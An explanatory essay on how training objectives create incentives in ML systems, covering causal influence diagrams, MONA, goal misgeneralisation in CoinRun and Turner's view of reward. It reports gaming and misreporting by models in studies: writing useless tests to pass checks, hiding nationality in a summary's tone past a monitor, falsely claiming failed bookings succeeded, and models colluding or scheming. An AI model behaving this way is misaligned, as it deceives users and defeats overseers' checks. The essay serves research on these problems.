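Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can be reframed as reinforcement learning, but doing so loses much of the structure that makes it interesting and tractable. They object to the practical claim. In the fuel example, the reframing also changes the answer from 0.4 to 0 if the builders use the loss after each announcement as the reward.

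### When a training method brings out the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether learners that are supposed to ignore their influence on later data actually do. In its two small tests, a learner can improve its results by changing its future data, and fails if it does.

In the supervised test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the first number's entire variance from the error on the next step. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and raising the second prediction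 doesn't reduce that error on average.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Its purpose was to find good learning rates, but it also copies the learners' parameters. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets a first number that is easy to predict, so it scores well and is copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the loss function was the same.

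The second test is a game in which a reinforcement-learning agent's reward depends on its current and previous moves. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 on the current step and raises it by 1 on the next. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −0.5. The discount factor was zero, so each agent should have maximized only its immediate reward and defected. Agents trained with population-based training often cooperated instead.

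Q-learning, a simpler algorithm with no outer loop, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. It estimates the average reward for each action. Because it tends to repeat its last move, it mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. A discount rate of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore its influence on the future.

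The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the next step easier then helps whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the normal level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

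It didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. In this simulation, seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders above 60% accuracy. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how strong they are on a real news site. It shows that a change in the training method can increase the shifts in users' interests and in the mix of users while the stated objective stays the same.

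### Drawing the paths

A *causal influence diagram* is a way to find such incentives before training. It has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility, and nodes for the other relevant variables, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training methods can have different diagrams, and therefore different incentives.

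For a fuel program that earns its score after each announcement, the main path is

forecast → drivers' behaviour → shortage → score

An arrow also runs straight from the forecast to the score, because the score compares the forecast with what happened. For a program trained on last week's records, the score depends on the new forecast and last week's shortage. The new forecast will still affect drivers and cause shortages this week, but no arrow leads from this week's shortage to the score. Next week's training will use this week's shortage, but that is a separate decision with its own score.

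*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as having an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X when its utility would change if its decision affected X differently while everything else stayed the same. For example, a program that forecasts 0 has an expected loss of 0.20, but its loss would have been 0.4 if drivers had reacted as though it had forecast 0.4. The program therefore has an incentive to control drivers' behaviour. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

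If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numerical values are. A path makes an incentive possible, but the diagram can't show whether there is one or how strong it is. These conclusions also depend on how well the diagram's author knows what affects what.

Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to redesign a recommender that could get more clicks by changing users' opinions. The new version would be rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for real clicks, so it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops the idea of removing an agent's incentive to control delicate parts of its environment while leaving its other incentives in place.

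The newspaper could do something similar by keeping some forecasts secret and scoring only those. Drivers can't react to a secret forecast, so the best one is 0.2, the true probability when nobody reads it. If the newspaper publishes 0.2, the true probability rises to 0.3. The program no longer has an incentive to influence drivers, but its published forecasts are too low by 0.1.

### Shortening the horizon

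Builders can also stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the sum of the reward for its current action and an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. The overseer must make the estimate before seeing the results, because approval based on results would restore the incentive to influence them.

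They varied the horizon in a small grid world. The agent has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent can get more reward by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. The researchers trained agents to look ahead anywhere from one step to the full 50.

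With accurate approval, the agent that looked ahead one step pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task, but even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons did well without blocking the camera. Another run started with a neural network that always blocked the camera, and training it with a one-step horizon removed the habit. This is good evidence that the method changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering that it can block the camera.

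Two experiments with language models each had two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its reward depended mainly on whether the program passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write useless tests. When the task was to sort a list, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. With the one-step horizon, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, well-designed tests.

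In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers set the rewards so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 for a rewarded answer and −1 for the other, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this by encoding nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with the one-step version scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its results.

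The experiment shows that reward from a later step can produce a hidden signal, but not that the monitor caused the hiding. The monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, so the model may have been evading it, but in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions and the model still used tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

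An agent with a short horizon gives up good plans along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues expect that their method would rarely, if ever, find something like AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that experts at first took for a mistake. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they consider monitoring sufficient. The approval also has to be actually independent of results. When they based it on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model again learned to signal nationality through tone.

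A short horizon wouldn't correct the fuel forecast, because the forecast changes the outcome it is scored against that same week. A program that maximizes only its next reward still does best by announcing 0.

### Feedback loops in deployed systems

In Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), Nathan Lambert argues that recommenders and filters take on much of the character of reinforcement learning, because companies release a model, collect data from the people it has affected, and train the next model on that data. Most of these companies don't describe their systems as agents with a horizon. One of his examples is a program that writes email subject lines to keep subscribers from leaving. If it learns to add emojis because they appeal to the people most likely to leave, it may annoy the most loyal customers, who then become the next group at risk.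 Lambert also lists differences from textbook reinforcement learning, such as updates that come hours to weeks apart and a world that changes for reasons unrelated to the model.

The loop Lambert describes is real, but a loop alone doesn't reward influence. The retrained fuel program is also in a loop, and it settles on the correct forecast. Influence is rewarded when someone chooses between models by their results after release. If the newspaper tried one program that always announced 0 and another that always announced 0.4, each for long enough, it would find average losses of about 0.20 and 0.24 and keep the first. Companies often choose between models this way, giving each to a different group of users and keeping the one with better results. This selection can act like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, even if each model was trained only on old data.

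Training directly on users' ratings comes closer to rewarding influence over future data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a language model on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings. This exploits what users don't know when they rate, but it doesn't necessarily change any later data.

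Another test by Williams and colleagues did involve later data. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try the harmful thing and then give higher ratings. They call this set-up unrealistic, since few harmful decisions bring benefits so quickly.

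They also found that a model can learn to behave this way only with the users on whom it works. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, and the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. A test on average users could easily miss this. Since other language models played the users, the experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens with real people.

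### An incentive that nobody acts on

All these arguments about objectives are open to the objection that a learner may never find or pursue the influence its objective rewards. Krueger and colleagues make this point themselves. They call an incentive *present* if influencing the data would improve the learner's results, *revealed* if the learner would tend to learn to influence the data given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it actually does. A causal influence diagram can identify only incentives that may be present.

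In the fuel example, a program would have to try announcing both 0 and 0.4 to discover that 0 gives a lower average loss, by 0.04. Because results vary from week to week, it would need about 420 forecasts of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error. If it tried only small changes, such as 0.39 instead of 0.4, it would need about 85,000 of each. A weekly forecaster would never make that many, but a recommender with millions of users might in a day.

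Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment in which the incentive was present but the learners stopped acting on it. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. They would have earned the most by taking turns to win at a very low price. During training they tried to coordinate, sometimes by encoding their spending limits in their opening bids, and received higher rewards when they did. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did with a short horizon. The researchers suspect that their training set-up caused this, so a better one might have produced collusion.

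The reply is a good reason not to infer a system's behaviour from its objective, and whether trained systems pursue reward at all is a separate question. But it gives builders little assurance about the next version of a system, since Krueger and colleagues made learners that had passed their tests fail them by changing only the training method. The reply also doesn't help with influence that no objective rewards. If the newspaper checked its program's forecasts against events, it would soon catch the program that always announces 0, but the program that announces 0.4 would pass every such check while doubling the number of shortages.

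## What does a policy leave unsaid about the system that follows it?

A complete policy determines everything a system will do, but nobody who evaluates a real system sees the whole policy. The builders of a spam filter can compute π for any message they choose. But even if messages were only 20 words long and used a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible messages, and ten million tests would cover almost none of them.

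The policy also doesn't specify what produces the behaviour. One filter might let a hospital's letters through because the sender's address is on a list, and another because the letters mention appointments. Both would pass a test on the hospital's past mail. If the hospital then changed its address, the first filter would start blocking its letters and the second wouldn't. An evaluator who knew how each filter worked could have predicted this, even though their test results were the same.

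### Many rewards fit one policy

One way to predict a system's behaviour in new situations is to work out what it is trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* attempts this by inferring a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable reward, but it isn't evidence that the system pursues that reward, since the others fit the behaviour equally well.

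Even with the zero reward excluded, many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a spam filter has never made a mistake because every message so far has been easy. Its behaviour fits a reward that penalises losing a hospital letter and letting spam into the inbox equally, but also one that penalises losing the letter ten times as heavily. These rewards favour different actions for a message that has a 20% chance of being a hospital letter and is otherwise spam. If both penalties are 1, the expected penalty is 0.8 for the inbox and 0.2 for the spam folder, so the spam folder is better. If the penalty for losing the letter is 10, the figures are 0.8 and 2, so the inbox is better.

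Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined even with unlimited data. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues consider a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to an exact formula. If the filter followed that formula, the frequency of its errors would show the relative weight its policy gave to losing a letter and letting spam through.

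Even then, the reward can change in two ways without changing the policy. One is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose an agent moves from a start to a middle state for a reward of 0, and then to the end for a reward of 10. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, its return is 9. If Φ is 2 at the start, 5 in the middle and 0 at the end, the new rewards are 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, for a return of 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7. Every other route from the start also loses 2, so the ranking of routes stays the same.

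The second change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average fixed, and this one can be dangerous. Suppose a filter can ask its owner about a doubtful message, and she answers half the time. The true reward for asking is 1 whether or not she answers. A reward of −99 when she answers and 101 when she doesn't also averages 1, so it fits the filter's behaviour just as well. Then the owner gets busy and ignores 90% of the questions. The true reward still averages 1, but the other one now averages 0.9 × 101 − 0.1 × 99 = 81, and a filter trained on it would pester her about everything. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Wherever the probabilities of an action's results have changed, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value at all. (The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state.)

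Most of this ambiguity is harmless to a developer who only wants the best policy in the original environment, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict how the system will behave in a new one.

Asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour can narrow down the possible rewards much further, and people's mistakes help here too. In the simplest version of the Boltzmann formula, a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time when their returns differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3, so the error rate measures the size of the difference. A person who never erred would give the same answers in both cases. This only works if people's errors follow the formula.

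### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without any such assumption about errors. They describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. They write about human behaviour, but the mathematics applies to any policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore its reward and always produce the same policy.

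Suppose we know exactly how a filter files every message. Here are three explanations that fit perfectly:

- Its reward is always zero, and its planner files mail this way whatever the reward is.
- It gets a reward of 1 for the folder it actually chooses and 0 for any other, and it picks the folder with the highest immediate reward.
- It gets a reward of −1 for the folder it actually chooses and 0 for any other, and it picks the folder with the lowest immediate reward.

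These three explanations look like cheating, but preferring simpler explanations may not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program that describes any correct explanation needs only a short addition to compute the policy, and another short addition turns that policy into any of the three. If the simplest correct explanation takes 1,000,000 bits and the additions take 500 in total, each of the three takes at most 1,000,500. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. This last claim is a conjecture, and the rest of the argument depends on using a programming language in which the additions are short.

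Choosing the simplest explanation of a policy also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose an agent tries to protect hospital letters and usually succeeds. If we reverse the sign of its reward, and its planner reverses the sign again before doing anything else, we get an agent that tries to lose the letters and usually fails. The two agents have the same policy and nearly the same complexity. Watching the agent in more environments can't help, because both explanations predict the same behavior there too.

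Guessing the reward wrong can lead to a large loss. Any policy chosen without knowing the reward will, for some reward, lose at least half as much as the worst choice could. Suppose one of two folders earns 1 and the other −1. Compared with always choosing the right folder, always choosing the wrong one loses 2, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable decision, which observation alone can't supply. An AI system's training record can also help us infer its aims. If a filter received a penalty for each complaint and complaints fell steadily, it would be unreasonable to think that it was trying to provoke complaints and getting worse at it. But that inference relies on the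 filter's training history, which π doesn't contain.

### The coin and the right-hand wall

An agent's goal may remain unclear even when we know its training reward and can see that it is competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. In testing, the coin could be anywhere the character could reach.

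The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck or is killed by a monster has a different problem, because its abilities haven't carried over. Since an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, the researchers measured how often the agents would have touched an invisible coin. The agents touched the real coin somewhat more often than that, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

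When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably. Those were the only levels where going right and reaching the coin earned different rewards.

"Go right" was a guess, since the agents might have been heading for the end wall, so the researchers tested it by making that wall permeable. Each agent had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward during training. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the actor carried on through it. But the critic typically gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned much about the coin. The policy describes only the actor's choices, so someone who had only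 the policy would have known nothing about the critic.

Agents learned other substitutes in other games. One that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape, although training had never rewarded one over the other. In another maze, agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys were later made plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the last chests, even though half were useless.

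Later work confirmed the CoinRun result and found more ways to prevent it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents could learn to pursue coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 of the original levels generalised correctly after it continued to learn on the test levels without rewards. These remedies worked because the researchers knew which coincidence to remove, or because the agent had access to levels without it. The builders of a spam filter, however, may not know that every hospital letter in their data happens to come from the same address.

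### Does a trained system aim for its reward?

An agent in CoinRun might also learn to value the reward itself, and would then rather change its score than find coins. Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect this. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

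His argument starts from policy-gradient training, where a reward only scales the updates and the agent doesn't have to observe it. Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network processes information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and put it in bins. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, training would strengthen button-pressing, and it would collect less rubbish in future. A robot that cares about putting away rubbish therefore has a reason not to press the button.

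One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object on every training level, an agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about food, friends or love. A second objection is that theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

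He later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the environment. He also accepts that intelligent agents may have a secondary interest in reward, and that Hutter's AIXI would maximise reward by definition.

Some critics think this scope is too narrow, because other algorithms choose each action by predicting reward, either by estimating the return from each option or by planning with a learned model. A comment under *Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking even from networks that don't work this way. When training covers many environments, a general habit of working out what earns reward can improve in all of them. With ten tasks of 100 updates each, a habit that helps with only one task gets 100 updates, while a habit of seeking reward could get 1,000, provided learning on one task transfers to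 the others. Turner's essay also mentions that a broad range of tasks might have this effect.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats the disagreement as being about which of several equally successful motivations will emerge. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three families. Fitness-seekers aim for reward, or for something else closely tied to gaining influence over the deployed system's behaviour. Schemers behave well in training to gain power to pursue some other long-term goal. Kludges are mixtures of narrower habits that training happened to favour, such as hard-coding test answers or flattering the user. At their best, all three behave the same way in training, so a developer can't tell from a high training reward which one the system has. In this model, a "motivation" is only a way to predict behaviour, and Redwood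 Research doesn't claim that the network contains a corresponding part.

*Two notions of a goal* separates learning from acting, which removes part of the disagreement. A training algorithm can adjust a system towards higher reward while the system itself pursues something else, and once the weights are frozen, the system stops learning but continues to act. Turner is right that training on a reward doesn't imply aiming for it. But his argument can't establish how often trained systems do aim for it, especially when they start as language models already trained on a great deal of text about rewards. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet tried to analyse that case.

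The instructions that accompany a rewarded action raise the same difficulty. Suppose two copies of a language model learn to pass programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, which the first copy's instructions forbid and the second copy's permit. Their developers reward both equally often. Both copies' behaviour fits the motivation "break rules when it pays", but the second copy's also fits "follow instructions". If both copies then get an unrelated task with a rule against deleting files, those two motivations would lead to different actions.

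Since the instructions are part of z, we can describe this experiment by saying that the copies earned the same rewards in different states. But we can't predict from that description what either copy will do with the files, because π can assign any probabilities to actions in a state that never came up in training. To predict that, a developer needs a theory of which situations the network treats as similar, or has to test both copies on tasks unlike the ones they trained on.

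### An agent or a device?

Talking about a system's motivations assumes that it is worth describing as an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to test this assumption. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we usually explain planets by physical mechanisms and animals by their beliefs and goals. The paper defines a *device* as a system described by its outputs for each input, and an *agent* as one described by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour.

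In a simplified example, a robot on a grid can move in four directions and takes a ten-step route through squares it hasn't visited before. If we describe it as a device whose rule is equally likely to send it in any direction from each new square, the route has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If we describe it as an agent that has 16 equally likely destinations and, when heading for one of them, takes each step of the observed route with probability 0.9, the probability is 0.9¹⁰ / 16, or about 0.022. The agent description makes the route about 23,000 times more probable, because one destination explains all ten moves.

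Langosco and colleagues used such a test to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment but the agent description still predicts its behaviour better than the device description. The table shows their results for four kinds of behaviour on a small grid. Smaller numbers in the middle two columns mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | −log probability, if an agent | −log probability, if a device | Probability of being an agent |
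|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and gets lost from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separates an agent with the wrong goal from a system that has lost its abilities. But its result depends on which goals and devices the evaluator considers and the prior probability assigned to each. Langosco and colleagues found it hard to define useful probabilities for goals, and warn that the calculation soon becomes impossible in large environments. Even when the calculation is possible, it shows only which description predicts behaviour better, so the test would still classify a lookup table as an agent if the table were long enough to imitate the robot perfectly.

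### Recovering a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that behaviour can establish something about what an agent has learned, if the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals. From such an agent's policy alone, they can calculate the approximate probability of each result of each action. They call these probabilities a *world model*.

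Their agents receive a goal along with the history, so the policy has the form π(a|h, goal). A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one its actions favour. Suppose a robot's door opens on 30% of pushes. A researcher tells the robot to push the door 100 times, and to signal beforehand whether it is aiming for at most k openings or for more than k. A competent robot will aim for more than k when k is 10 and for at most k when k is 60. It will switch at a value of k close to 30, so the researcher can estimate the probability without watching the door.

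Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate from the policy. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.105. With n = 501, it is at most 0.033. Rare events are harder to estimate, because even a small error can exceed the probability. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, the bound is about 0.0067, nearly seven times P. An agent could therefore be very capable and still be unable to distinguish a disaster that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that never happens.

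The theorem assumes the agent observes the full state of its environment and always takes the same action after the same history and goal. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The goals must have more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover nothing from an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, because the same policy can be optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. So the theorem does not establish that an ordinary spam filter, which handles one message at a time for a single purpose, has any model of its owner or of spammers.

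The success condition may be less restrictive in practice. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents could handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that can't observe everything and to randomness.

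This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result about how little a policy determines, because the two papers make different assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and an environment. Richens and colleagues infer the environment from a policy and known goals, assuming that the agent is good at achieving them. Without that assumption, the robot's switch at 30 could be a quirk of its planner. Their result also fits with the agents-and-devices test. A device's table of responses can encode a world model if it covers enough goals, but the device needn't use that model to plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy contains the information.

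### What to record besides the policy

An analyst who describes a system as a policy should therefore keep the training data and the objective alongside the policy. For the CoinRun agents, the useful fact to record was that the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. Such facts tend not to show up in averages, so the analyst has to look for features that never varied or always occurred together. For a language model, the record should include the instructions that accompanied each rewarded answer, which later events counted towards the reward, and whether the weights still change after release.

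A test score needs a description of the states the test covered. If a filter makes no errors on 3,000 messages, its error rate is probably below 0.1%, since a filter with that error rate would pass such a test only about 5% of the time. But this applies only to messages drawn the same way as the test messages. If the CoinRun agents had passed 3,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, the result would have been no evidence of how they would act with the coin anywhere else.

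Finally, the analyst should record any evidence about internal mechanisms and how the researchers obtained it. The critic's estimates in CoinRun showed that the wall mattered to one part of the system and the coin mattered to neither part. Researchers also train small programs (*probes*) to read information, such as the position of pieces on a board, from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues caution that when people supply the answers for training a probe, it can be unclear whether the network contains the world model or the probe has learned it. A stronger test is to change the internal signal and see whether the system acts as if the world had changed. For the hospital's mail, a builder could find the signal that seems to mean "this is about an appointment", switch it off, and check whether the filter starts to lose the letters.
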